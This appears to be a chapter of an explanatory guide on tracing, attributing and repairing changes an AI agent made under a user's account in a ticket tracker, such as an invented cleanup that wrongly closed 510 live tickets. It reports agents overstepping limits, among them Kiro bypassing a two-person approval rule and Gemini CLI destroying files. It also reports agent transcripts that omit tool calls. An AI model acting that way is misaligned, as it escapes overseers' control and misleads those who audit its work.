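*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, lists what a record of a tool call should contain: the tool, the format of its inputs, the values the agent passed, the result, and whatever later used that result. The values matter most for this match because they include the ticket key and the new status. The result shows whether the call succeeded.

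The investigator should look for calls without a matching change and changes without a matching call. An unmatched call may have failed, or the ticket may already have been closed. An unmatched change may have been made by a person, an automation rule or an agent that nobody has found, or the log may be missing the call. Zhao recommends this two-way comparison with a record that the agent doesn't write. The item history qualifies because the tracker writes it.

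Times in different logs rarely agree exactly. In Zhao's example, a person approves an email at 10:02:11, the agent logs the sending at 10:02:14 and the mail server logs the delivery at 10:02:15. These differences are real delays, but others come from clocks that are out of sync. Maya's first agent closed about one ticket a second, so matching by time alone would pair many calls with the wrong tickets if the logs differed by three seconds.

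A better method is to convert all times to UTC, pair the entries by ticket, field and value, and then calculate the typical time difference, which is three seconds in the table. If an agent closed the same ticket twice, the investigator can subtract three seconds from the history times to see which call belongs to which closure. A single bulk call needs a wider time window, because the tracker may take minutes to process all the tickets in it.

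### Logs without ticket keys

Some logs don't have enough detail for this match. For example, Atlassian doesn't list the ticket key among the details it logs for MCP tool calls. If the key is missing, the investigator can only compare totals.

Suppose the log shows 60 successful calls to close a ticket in one minute, and the histories show 60 closures under Maya's name. If each call closed one ticket, the agent made all 60 closures. If the next minute has 60 calls and 63 closures, three closures came from somewhere else, but the totals don't show which three. Over the full ten minutes, totals of 600 calls and 614 closures would show only that 14 closures came from somewhere else. The session transcript can show which tickets the agent closed if it includes the inputs of each call.

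But the agent's own software writes the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 365 unaltered records from coding agents with a separate ledger of the messages between the agent software and the model. It found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent's records looked complete but left out tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had refused to carry out these calls, so similar omissions wouldn't hide any ticket changes.

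A language model is unlikely to be much help in checking whether a transcript is complete. Dai and colleagues made one agent program omit a reply from its record in 14 runs. Two models judged 7 and 8 of these records to be unfaithful, but they also rejected 5 of 13 and 11 of 14 honest records, respectively. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing records with a separate ledger caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. For tickets, the investigator should likewise compare the transcript with the tracker's own records instead of judging whether it reads well.

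### Changes made by automation rules

An automation rule can make changes triggered by an agent look like a person's. Suppose an agent using Maya's account closes a parent ticket, and a rule that also runs as Maya then closes its five sub-tasks. The ticket histories show six closures under her name, but the agent's tool-call log contains only the first, so the other five could be mistaken for closures she made by hand.

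Before attributing an unmatched change to a person, the investigator should check the rule's log of past runs. If an agent's change triggered the rule, Maya didn't decide on any of the five closures, so they belong with the agent's changes, with a note naming the rule.

A short delay between two changes is weaker evidence that one caused the other. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links a model's output to later actions on the same computer. It checks which program started which, whether the output and the action share details such as a file name, and whether the action followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds. The paper gives case studies but no rate of wrong links. *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that an effect delayed by several hours falls outside any such window. Changes made by a rule that closes sub-tasks overnight would also fall outside it, but the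 rule's run log may still show the trigger.

The trail can also end at a rule that calls an agent. Maqsood (2025), in *How can I access telemetry/monitoring logs of a rovo agent run?*, asked Atlassian's community forum where to find what Rovo had decided during such runs. Two experienced users replied in November 2025 that this record wasn't available. One said only direct chats showed traces and suggested giving the agent a logging skill that writes its main steps to the ticket. The skill would cover only later runs, and Atlassian may have made a record available since then.

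### What timing adds in Maya's case

If no identifiers or tool-call logs are available, an investigator can try to identify the agent's changes by their speed. Suppose the investigator attributes a closure to the agent if it came within two seconds of the previous closure under Maya's name. The agent closed its 600 tickets in 20 bursts of 30, pausing between bursts while the model prepared the next calls. The rule therefore misses the first closure in each burst and flags the other 580.

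Maya's bulk edit closed 10 tickets in quick succession, just after one of the agent's closures, so the rule flags all 10. It leaves out her 4 single closures because they fell in the pauses.

| | Closed by the agent | Closed by Maya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule | 580 | 10 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 600 | 14 | 614 |

Precision is the share of flagged closures that the agent made, and recall is the share of the agent's closures that the rule flagged. Attributing every closure to the agent provides a simple comparison:

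| Method | Precision | Recall | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second rule | 580 / 590 = 98.3% | 580 / 600 = 96.7% | 30 |
| Attribute all 614 to the agent | 600 / 614 = 97.7% | 600 / 600 = 100% | 14 |

The timing rule adds only 0.6 percentage points of precision and makes more than twice as many mistakes as the other method. Both methods score well mainly because the agent made almost all the closures. It is more useful to measure how many of Maya's 14 closures the rule identifies as hers. It identifies 4 and attributes her whole bulk edit to the agent. A stricter limit, such as half a second, might not help, because a tracker may process a bulk edit faster than an agent can send separate calls.

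Matching closures to the agent's tool calls can settle both the 24 closures that the timing rule didn't flag and the 10 it flagged wrongly. The investigator doesn't know which 10 of the 590 flagged closures are wrong, so all 614 have to be checked. Of these, 600 have a matching call, including the 20 agent closures that the timing rule missed, while Maya's 14 have none.

A missing call shows that Maya closed the ticket only if the log records the ticket key, new status and result of each call, and covers both agents for the whole ten minutes. The investigator also has to rule out closures by automation rules.

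### Other behavioural signals

The order of the changes can help when the time between them doesn't. An agent working through search results may close tickets in the order they were last updated. If Maya's 10 bulk-edited tickets interrupt that sequence, that suggests the agent didn't change them. Repeated wording is less useful, because a bulk edit can also put the same comment on every ticket.

An account's active hours can reveal automation when observed over weeks. According to *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing* (2013), many Wikipedia accounts without a bot label never paused for more than a couple of hours in 32 days. But *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) examined 50 bots and found some whose active hours closely resembled those of people. In a ten-minute incident during Maya's working day, the time of a change doesn't help show whether she or the agent made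 it.

Most research on these signals compares accounts that belong to either people or bots. Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying bot activity in GitHub pull request and issue comments*, come closest to Maya's situation. They trained a program on the words in comments from separate accounts and tested it on comments from mixed accounts, where people also let tools post under their names. It misclassified only 3 of 177 bot comments but 76 of 203 human ones, or 37%, compared with about 14% of human comments on separate accounts. As a result, 30% of the mixed-account comments it attributed to bots were by people.

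In the main test, Golzadeh and colleagues' program mistook some human comments for a bot's, including "Closing this as resolved by #72". People often write short, formulaic comments like this when they close tickets. The bots in the study also predate today's agents, and Golzadeh and colleagues doubted that their program would work on bots with more advanced language.

For newer agents, the main evidence comes from pull requests. Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) told five coding agents apart with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.2%. But all the pull requests it tested came from agents. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) added pull requests labeled as human and separated the two groups mainly by their descriptions and commit messages. Code changes alone gave a much weaker result. A ticket closure often has no text, so this method would have little to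 analyze.

*Bot detection in Wikidata using behavioral and other informal cues* (2018) looked for unmarked bots in Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit. In the table, ROC-AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random bot above a random person. PR-AUC also depends on precision, so it is more sensitive to false alarms when bots are rare.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
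| Golzadeh and colleagues, main test | 9,515 comments by bots and people with separate accounts | F1 0.88 |
| Golzadeh and colleagues, mixed accounts | 380 comments by bots and people with shared accounts | F1 0.78 |
| Ghaleb, *AgenTag* | Balanced samples from 33,580 agent and 6,618 human pull requests | F1 0.89, or 0.85 from titles and descriptions alone |
| Wikidata study | Unmarked bots and people | ROC-AUC 0.985, PR-AUC 0.845 |

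Only the 380-comment test measures how well a program can separate a person's work from a tool's on a shared account. *AgenTag* includes 458 pull requests that Claude Code made under developers' own accounts, but it doesn't compare them with work the same developers did by hand. Its human labels are also unreliable, since 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests (5%) contain explicit signs of AI help. When Ghaleb tested the program on titles and descriptions from projects it hadn't seen in training, the F1 score fell to 0.81.

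*AI Identity* (2026) argues that behaviour can't serve as an identity signal, because an agent may respond differently to the same prompt. Ghaleb's results suggest that agents do have recognisable habits on average. These may be enough to decide which changes to check first, but not to determine who closed a particular ticket.

### Changes that a person approved

Some agents ask for approval before they act. The agent may choose the tickets and their new status, and Maya may then click "Accept", possibly just once for all 600 closures. These changes should count as the agent's, with a note that she approved them, because investigators need to trace how the agent chose the tickets.

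The note should include what she approved. In another part of Zhao's example, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the action in the chat. The company's policy requires prior approval naming the recipient and the exact attachment, but the system that issues these approvals has no record of one. The click shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation under that person's account, not what the person understood.

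In a tracker, a prompt would show that Maya approved this particular closure if it listed WEB-518 and its new status, but not if it read only "Continue with the cleanup?" The approval may also be in a different log from the change, a common failure according to *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf*, a guide from the security vendor Cantina. The investigator may then have to match approvals to changes by ticket and time, as with tool calls.

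Conversely, Maya might read an agent's list of stale tickets and close some herself. These closures are hers, even though the agent suggested them. *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata* (Wang, Ahamed and Matthews, 2026) found many similar mixtures in the tags that Wikipedia attaches to edits. People running tools by hand were the first to use some tags that seemed to be only for bots. A note about the agent's suggestion is therefore more informative than the label alone.

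### Asking the person and assigning labels

For the changes still unattributed, someone should show Maya each ticket's title and closing time and ask what she remembers, preferably the same day. It helps to include a few closures whose author is already known from the logs. If she claims several of the agent's closures as her own, her other answers deserve less weight. Her browser history may also show which tickets she opened.

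If the investigator mistakenly attributes Maya's closure to the agent, someone may reopen a ticket that she closed on purpose. The ticket then returns to the team's active list, where she can notice it, but reopening it may also trigger an email to a customer. If the investigator mistakenly attributes the agent's closure to Maya, the ticket drops out of the review and may stay closed, with the customer's problem unsolved, until the customer complains.

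How much each mistake costs also depends on the repair. If the team reviews every agent change before reversing it, wrongly including Maya's 10 bulk-edited tickets costs only a little extra review time. If the team reverses all agent changes at once, the same mistake undoes her work. A forced choice between "agent" and "human" would hide this uncertainty, so the investigator should use three labels:

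| Label | Evidence | What to do with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A direct identifier, a matching tool call, or a rule that an agent's change triggered | Review it, since the agent may have been right |
| Human | An identifier that belongs only to the person, a reliable recollection, or no match in complete tool-call and rule logs | Leave it alone |
| Undetermined | Only behavioural signals, conflicting records, or a gap in the logs | Check the ticket by hand before changing it |

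Zhao gives a short proof that the third label is necessary. If two sequences of events would leave the same records, a rule based only on those records must give the same answer for both. If the correct answers differ, any definite answer will be wrong in one case. Telling the two sequences apart requires an additional record.

A complete tool-call log shows that the agent closed 600 tickets under Maya's account and Maya closed 14. Suppose instead that the log is missing one minute, in which the agent closed 60 tickets and Maya closed one. All 61 closures start as "undetermined". If Maya recognises the ticket she closed and her browser history shows that she opened it, its label changes to "human". The other 60 stay "undetermined" unless the agent's transcript includes the missing calls.

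## Finding which changes were wrong and what they set off

Once the investigator knows which closures the agent made, the team has to decide which to keep, since an agent's closure can be correct. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (2023) examined an earlier form of automatic closing in 20 large open-source projects that used Stale bot, a program that closes inactive pull requests. The bot could help projects clear a backlog and improve their review process, but it could also discourage contributors, especially new or occasional ones.

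### Writing down what Maya meant

"Stale" is too vague for either the agent or the people checking its work. Maya should write down the rule she had in mind, preferably before she sees the list of closed tickets, so that she doesn't adjust the rule to fit the result.

GitHub's *Close Stale Issues and PRs*, a ready-made cleanup program, illustrates the choices such a rule involves. By default, it labels an issue "Stale" after 60 days without activity and closes it after another 7. A team can exempt issues by label, assignee or milestone (a planned release or goal), and can exclude those created before a chosen date.

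Maya's rule might be "Close a ticket if nobody has worked on it or commented for 180 days, unless it has an assignee, is in an active sprint, or is holding up another open ticket." When reviewers check whether anyone has worked on a ticket, they should ignore bulk updates such as a script relabeling every issue. In GitHub's program, any update restarts the count by default, so a script like that would make abandoned issues look active.

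Maya's rule also applies only to tickets that were hers to close. If the agent closed a ticket in another team's project, that team should decide whether the closure was right.

### Testing tickets against their earlier state

Reviewers need to know what each ticket looked like just before the agent closed it. Jira's search language, JQL, can answer part of this. According to Atlassian's *JQL operators*, the operators `WAS` and `CHANGED` search past values, but only for status, assignee, priority, resolution, reporter and fix version. If the cleanup happened on 5 October, this search lists the tickets that went straight from "In Progress" to "Closed" under Maya's name that day:

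`status CHANGED FROM "In Progress" TO "Closed" BY maya ON "2026/10/05"`

The results may include tickets that Maya closed herself, so reviewers should keep only those on the list of 600 agent closures. Atlassian's *JQL fields* shows that neither operator works for sprints or comments, so reviewers have to get sprint and comment data from the exported records.

| Question | Where to find the answer in Jira | The closure is probably wrong if |
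|---|---|---|
| Was the ticket in an active sprint? | Sprint changes in the item history | The sprint was still running |
| Was someone responsible for it? | A `WAS` search on the assignee, or the item history | It had an assignee |
| Had anyone commented recently? | Dates of the exported comments | A person had commented in the past 180 days |
| Did other work depend on it? | `workItemLink["is blocked by"] = WEB-212`, which lists the tickets that WEB-212 blocks | One of those tickets was open |

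A script can run these tests on all 600 tickets, which leaves people to read the ones that pass. Each closure then goes into one of three groups:

- **Right:** WEB-131 asked for a change to a page that the company has since removed. It had no assignee, and nobody had touched it for 14 months.
- **Wrong:** WEB-518 was in progress when the agent closed it.
- **Unclear:** WEB-290 had no assignee and no activity for 200 days, so it fits Maya's rule. But it describes a bug that nobody has tried to reproduce, and someone who knows the product should look at it.

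The agent that made the changes is a poor choice to review them. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a user's report about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. An agent with a false belief about Maya's tickets could likewise use that belief to check its own closures.

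Waiting for people to reopen tickets is no substitute for a review either, because many people never notice that a ticket has closed. Next.js's three reopened issues, for example, are a weak measure of error.

### Estimating the damage from 60 tickets

Reading 600 tickets at three minutes each takes 30 hours. A random sample of 60 takes three hours and gives the team a reasonable idea of how bad the cleanup was.

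The sample has to be random. If the agent worked from the oldest ticket to the newest, the first 60 tickets it closed would be the ones most likely to be stale. A reviewer can number the 600 tickets and use a spreadsheet to pick 60 at random.

Suppose 9 of the 60 closures prove right and 51 wrong. The estimated share of right closures is 9/60, or 15%, but another 60 tickets would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares in small samples, gives a plausible range:

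(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of right closures in the sample (0.15), *n* is the sample size (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.171 ± 0.090, or about 8% to 26%. Among 600 closures, that means roughly 49 to 157 were right and 443 to 551 were wrong. If some tickets in the sample are unclear, the team can calculate the interval twice, first counting them as right and then as wrong.

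The sample estimates how many closures were wrong, but it doesn't identify which of the 540 unread tickets were closed correctly. It can still help the team choose a default. Reopening all 600 tickets would needlessly reopen between 49 and 157, while leaving them all closed would keep at least 443 live tickets off the team's list. Even if only 443 closures were wrong, they would outnumber the right ones by 2.8 to 1. Reopening all the tickets is therefore the better default unless a needless reopening does almost three times as much harm as leaving a live ticket closed.

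That could happen if each reopening emails a customer or wakes an engineer at night. Reviewing tickets one by one also makes more sense when most of the sampled closures are right, or when the change is harder to redo than a closure, such as a merge. "Everything" should mean only the agent's 600 closures, not Maya's 14. Tickets that colleagues have changed since the agent closed them need separate treatment during the repair.

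The sample may also show that the mistakes are unevenly spread across projects. If most of the correct closures come from one neglected project, the 15% figure doesn't apply to that project, and the team should sample it separately.

After checking every ticket and settling the unclear ones, Maya's team counts 90 correct closures and 510 wrong ones. These totals match the sample exactly only because the example is invented.

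### Tracing the knock-on effects

Reopening a wrongly closed ticket leaves many of its knock-on effects in place. The team should look for six kinds:

| Effect | How to find it | Can the team take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Sent-mail log, chat channels, email steps in automation rules | No, it can only send a correction |
| Stopped service-level clocks | Clock records on each ticket | Partly, since the clock may restart from zero |
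| Automation rules | The automation log | It depends on what the rule did |
| Closed linked tickets | Link searches, sub-tasks, item histories | Usually, but often one ticket at a time |
| Copies in other systems | List of integrations, then the other system's own history | Usually, if the copy accepts updates |
| Reports and staff metrics | Dashboards and scheduled reports that count closures | Live figures yes, reports already sent no |

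Notifications come first because people may already be acting on them. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (Synergetic Solutions, 2026) describes a fictional exercise in which a support agent makes 214 changes to hotel bookings across 19 customers overnight. By morning, two of the hotels have guests arriving that day whose bookings no longer match what they were told. A ticketing team should similarly start with the ticket closures that could lead a customer to act that day, for example by cancelling a repair visit. It should also group the notifications by recipient, so that someone who followed 40 of the tickets gets a single correction.

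**Service-level clocks** measure whether a service desk answers and resolves requests within the promised time. Suppose the desk promises to resolve requests within 72 hours, and the agent closes one that has been open for 70. The clock stops, and the request counts as resolved on time. If someone reopens it two hours later, Jira's service desk by default resets the time to resolution but not the time to first response, according to Atlassian's guide *Measure Time to first response SLA for reopened issues in a JSM project*. The team then appears to have another 72 hours, although the customer has already waited 72.

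A reset can also hide an earlier failure. In the Atlassian forum post *Re-opening a Jira ticket resets the SLA clocks*, S (2022) complained that requests that had missed their target no longer showed as failed after being reopened. The old measurement should still exist, since Atlassian's *Can SLA's have multiple cycles?* explains that finished cycles stay on the ticket, visible to staff but not to customers. Before reopening anything, the team should export each cycle's start, stop and elapsed times. Atlassian's *How to troubleshoot common issues with SLAs?* describes how to request these times and compare them with the item history.

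**Automation rules** have their own log, which records the time, rule, outcome and step details of each run, according to Atlassian's *What is an automation audit log?* Jira deletes entries after 90 days and can't recover them, so a record from 5 October would disappear in early January. The site-wide log is safer to search than a single project's log. An administrator can filter the log by ticket, but in a forum thread by Walia and Sampath (2025), Sampath said that this filter worked only in the site-wide log. Atlassian's *Project-level automation audit log only tracks certain work items* also reports that a project's log can leave out some runs of a rule that covers several projects.

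The team has to test every change a rule made in the same way as the agent's own changes. For example, a rule may have closed five sub-tasks of a parent ticket, and two of them may have been finished anyway. Where a status change starts another agent, as in Atlassian's feature-flag system, the team also has to look for code changes waiting for review or already merged.

**Linked tickets** can turn one mistaken change into many. In Zendesk, a customer-service system, staff can link many customers' reports of the same fault to one "problem" ticket. Solving the problem ticket also solves every linked report, even those with empty required fields, and copies the closing comment to those that were still unsolved. An agent that wrongly solves a problem ticket with 40 linked reports changes 41 tickets with one tool call. Reopening the problem ticket leaves the 40 reports solved, so someone has to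 find them on its Incidents tab and reopen them too.

**Copies in other systems** may lag behind the tracker. A sales database that updates every night could still show a ticket as open in the afternoon, then mark it closed at midnight, after the team has finished its checks. If the integration copies closures but ignores reopenings, the error will remain until somebody corrects it by hand. The team can look up 20 affected tickets in each connected system the next day.

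**Reports and metrics** can be wrong for months without anyone noticing. If the 14 tickets Maya closed herself were 10 days old on average and the 600 the agent closed were 200 days old, her average time to close a ticket that day would jump from 10 days to 196. The repair can also distort a report on reopened work, which may show that 510 of Maya's 614 closures, or 83%, were reopened. The team should exclude the agent's closures and the repairs from both figures and correct any reports managers have already received.

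### What the record should say about Maya

The item histories will still list all 614 closures under Maya's name. The team shouldn't try to rewrite the histories, but it can add an internal note to each affected ticket: "An AI agent using Maya's account closed this ticket on 5 October. Maya had asked for a cleanup of stale tickets and did not select this one." The note should also include the run ID, if there is one, and the name of someone who can review the decision.

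The incident report should give the exact request, the account used, how the agent chose the tickets, what Maya approved, and who gave the agent its access. Each fact should have its own line because different people may be involved. Writing only "Maya closed 510 live tickets" would blame her for all of it, and writing only "the AI closed 510 live tickets" would omit the request and the permissions.

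The name on an account is also only a lead as to who made a change. In Synergetic Solutions' exercise, the team discovers that a former contractor's account created a second credential months after the contractor left. The facilitator asks how the team will find out, without accusing anyone, whether the contractor was involved. Maya deserves the same caution until investigators have established who made the changes.

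Maya risks taking the blame simply because her name is the visible one. The researcher Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. According to AIhub, people in this position also continually correct the system's errors, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. Maya may well spend days helping to sort the 600 tickets, and the record should include that work.

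She is still partly responsible, because she made a vague request and may have approved the cleanup without reading the list. The administrator is responsible for letting an agent close hundreds of tickets without a limit, and the agent's maker is responsible for any defect in its software. Mike Cannon-Brookes's view that accountability stays with the user leaves little room for holding the administrator or the maker responsible.

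An agent's permissions can matter more than the request it was given. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes. An AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. In some of the study's 695 publicly reported incidents, an agent harmed people who had never used it, and the customers behind Maya's tickets would be in the same position.

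The organisation has to answer to those customers. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a passenger a false policy on bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, according to Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* The case concerned false information rather than a wrongly closed ticket, and other countries' courts don't have to follow it, but blaming the agent is unlikely to satisfy customers anywhere.

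Customers also need a way to object, which a log doesn't give them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that accountability requires someone who can question a decision and demand a correction. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems they reviewed, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, 2 showed means of recovery, and 1 showed a way for people to challenge an action. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, so the actual numbers could be higher. The correction Maya's team sends each customer should name the ticket, state that the closure was a mistake, and give a contact who can reopen it if the review got it wrong.

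## Choosing between a backup, the change history and a reversal

Maya's team now knows that the agent closed 510 tickets wrongly and 90 correctly. The team could restore either the whole tracker or only the affected tickets from a backup, put back old values from the item histories, or issue compensating actions such as reopening the tickets.

### Four ways to repair the same 510 tickets

Restoring the whole tracker replaces its current data with a copy from before the cleanup. The team doesn't need to know which changes were wrong, but it loses every change made since the copy. Maya's 14 closures, the second agent's 150 priority changes and the 90 correct closures would disappear, along with other people's work in every project. If the company's staff make 500 changes an hour, a restore after two hours discards 1,000 of their changes to correct 510 closures, and a restore after eight working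 hours discards 4,000. The restored tracker also has no record of the emails it sent about the closures.

To restore individual tickets, the team loads the backup into a separate, empty system, finds the 510 tickets and copies them back. This leaves other tickets unchanged, but copying back a whole ticket still overwrites any edits colleagues have made to it since the backup.

An item's history is often more precise than a backup. A nightly backup might be 14 hours old when the agent starts, while the history of WEB-518 shows that the ticket was "In progress" just before it closed. But a history covers only the fields the tracker records there, which in Jira leaves out comments.

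A compensating action goes through the tracker's normal workflow and leaves both the mistake and the correction on record. But reopening a ticket doesn't necessarily return it to its old status, because the workflow may send every reopened ticket to "To do". The change history and compensating actions therefore work best together. The history supplies the old value, and a compensating action applies it after a check that nobody has changed the field since the mistake.

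The times in this table are rough estimates for Maya's case.

| Method | What it needs | Time | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole system | A recent, complete backup | Minutes to a day, plus any wait for the provider | All work since the backup |
| Restore single tickets from a backup | A backup and an empty system to load it into | Hours to days | Later edits to those tickets, and sometimes their numbers |
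| Rebuild old values from item histories | Complete histories and a list of the wrong changes | Hours, with a script | Later edits to the same fields, if nobody checks for them |
| Issue compensating actions | A list of the wrong changes and permission to reverse them | Minutes to hours | Usually nothing, but it can trigger new emails and rules |

### Sagas and compensation

Compensating actions come from database research. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. A long transaction can lock records for hours and delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions repair the part that ran.

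Suppose a saga has five steps, T1 to T5, and each step has a compensating transaction, C1 to C5. If T4 fails, the full sequence is:

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can see and use the result of T1 long before C1 cancels it. Maya's colleagues could likewise see each of the cleanup's 600 steps immediately. But no step failed, so nothing triggered a reversal. Some newer agent software prepares compensating steps in advance, but nobody had done that for Maya's cleanup.

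*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) examines how undoing a mistaken transaction affects later transactions that read its results. A strict undo would also have to cancel those dependent transactions, then everything that depended on them, and so on. Compensation leaves the dependent work in place and aims only for a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the mistaken transaction had never happened.

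In one example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The purchase may already have led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop has to choose between a refund and store credit, and decide whether to cancel the stock order and whether to keep the customer on the list. The database can't settle these questions because the answers depend on the shop's policy.

The same thing can happen to a ticket:

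1. At 14:03 the agent closes WEB-518.
2. At 14:40 a colleague sees that it is closed and opens WEB-702 for the remaining work.
3. At 15:10 another colleague adds a browser version to WEB-518 in a comment.
4. The next morning the team reopens WEB-518.

The project now has two open tickets for the same work, but would have had only one without the agent's mistake. WEB-702 depends on the closure, so the team has to decide whether to merge it into WEB-518 or keep it. The comment doesn't depend on the closure, because it would be the same whether the ticket was open or closed. Two operations X and Y commute if their order doesn't affect the result, which Korth and colleagues write as X ∘ Y ≡ Y ∘ X. Closing a ticket and adding a comment normally commute, unless an automation rule reopens closed tickets that receive a comment.

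Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to finish once it has started. If the team's repair script stops after 340 of 510 tickets, the team should fix it and continue with ticket 341. Closing the first 340 again would only add more changes to sort out.

### What Jira can undo

Jira has long lacked a built-in way to undo a bulk change. A request on Atlassian's public tracker, *Creating a mechanism to undo bulk changes*, states that "as of now, one cannot undo this". It also proposes a history of bulk changes, so that people could at least find the affected tickets. The request was still listed in December 2025 and had only ten votes. In May 2026, SaaSJet's *Revert bulk changes in Jira* repeated that no built-in option existed. SaaSJet sells an app that reverts bulk changes, so it benefits from pointing this out, but its statement matches Atlassian's tracker. Atlassian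 could add an undo at any time, so an administrator should still check the current release notes.

According to SaaSJet, a user of its app can filter changes by project, date and the person who made them, tick the unwanted ones and revert them together. In Maya's case the filter by person would return all 764 changes under her name, so the team would still need its own list of the agent's closures. The app also has limits that matter for a repair:

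- It can restore a status only if the project's workflow allows that move. If "Closed" can't lead directly to "Blocked", the attempt fails.
- It can't return a ticket to a sprint that has since closed.
- It may be unable to restore the priority or type of a ticket that has moved to another project.
- It doesn't revert comments, logged work or links between tickets.

Deleted tickets are much harder to recover than closed ones. Someone with permission can reopen a closed ticket, which keeps its number, comments, links and history. Deletion from Jira is permanent, as Swathi Acharya of Atlassian confirmed on the company's forum in March 2026. Atlassian's *Restore deleted work items in Jira Cloud using local backup files*, updated in September 2026, still describes a recycle bin as a feature request. It recommends limiting who can delete tickets, and closing, cancelling or archiving tickets instead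 of deleting them.

If a team has a site backup from before the deletion, it can load the backup into an empty site and copy the missing tickets from there, according to a forum answer from May 2026. Moving them back through a CSV file does not preserve their item histories. Without a backup, the team can rebuild tickets from old notification emails, but Atlassian warns that each rebuilt ticket gets a new number. Requests for a sprint recycle bin and a way to restore attachments still had the status "Gathering Interest" on Atlassian's tracker in March 2025.

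Whole projects are better protected than individual tickets. In Holton's forum thread *Concerned about Claude and Atlassian MCP* (2026), an experienced user explained that a deleted project goes to the trash, and an administrator can restore it from there. An agent that deletes a project may therefore do less lasting damage than one that deletes 600 tickets inside it. Another user in the thread didn't think Atlassian's MCP connector could delete anything as of April 2026, though an agent with its own API token could bypass the connector.

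SaaSJet also offers a recycle bin for single tickets, which it says can restore many types of field and the link between a ticket and its sub-tasks. However, SaaSJet's *Restore deleted Jira work items* says the app stores deleted tickets only after someone turns this option on. Buying the app after an incident therefore won't bring back tickets the agent has already deleted. Before relying on any such product, a team can delete a test ticket with comments, attachments, links and sub-tasks, restore it, and see what is missing.

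### How Atlassian restored 883 deleted sites

Restoring some records without overwriting others can be slow even for the company that runs the tracker. In April 2022, a maintenance script at Atlassian, with no AI involved, cut 775 customers off from their products, some for up to 14 days (Atlassian, 2022).

Atlassian wanted to remove an old app called Insight – Asset Management from customers' sites. A site holds all of a customer's products, such as Jira and Confluence. The team requesting the removal provided the IDs of entire sites instead of the app's IDs. The deletion API accepted both kinds of ID and gave no warning about what it would delete.

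Several checks missed the mistake. Reviewers looked at which function the script called, but not at what the IDs referred to. The test environment didn't contain those IDs, so testing there couldn't reveal the problem. A first live run on 30 sites went well because the IDs for those sites dated from before the mix-up and were correct.

The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites, including some of Atlassian's own. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process. The first customer complained at 07:46, and by 08:53 Atlassian had traced the problem to the script.

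Atlassian had backups and could restore any single data store to an earlier point in time. It could also have restored all its customers to a new environment. But each data store held many customers' data, and more than 99.6% of customers were still working normally. Restoring a shared store to an earlier point would have erased the work those customers had done since then. Engineers had to extract the affected customers' data from the backups and put it back into systems that other customers were using. Atlassian had done this for single sites before, but had no automated process for hundreds of them.

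It used two methods:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Site identifiers | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | More than 30, many in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours for a batch | About 12 hours for a site |
| Period | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

Engineers first created a new site for each deleted one. Many systems had stored the old site's identifiers, so the engineers had to replace them throughout the data and coordinate with the makers of outside apps. At that pace the work would have taken three weeks. On 9 April the team proposed recreating the deleted records with their original identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. However, the engineers had to adapt their scripts and test the new method while still running the old one.

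Atlassian restored most customers' main databases to a point five minutes before the deletion, so that the databases would be consistent with each other. For 57 customers restored early on, staff retrieved backups by hand, and some Confluence and Insight databases were restored to an earlier point than the rest. An audit found the discrepancy, and Atlassian later recovered the missing data. More than 450 support engineers helped check the restored sites before customers got them back.

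The script had also deleted contact details, and most affected customers couldn't use the normal support form because it required a valid site address. A company whose service desk is damaged could have the same problem, so it should keep a copy of its customers' contact details outside the service desk.

For a ticket cleanup, the most useful part of Atlassian's experience concerns identifiers. Code changes, emails and other tickets refer to WEB-518 by its number, and those references still work if the team reopens the ticket. If the team has to create a replacement under a new number, someone must find and correct each reference, much as Atlassian's engineers did with the first method.

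### What PocketOS lost and recovered

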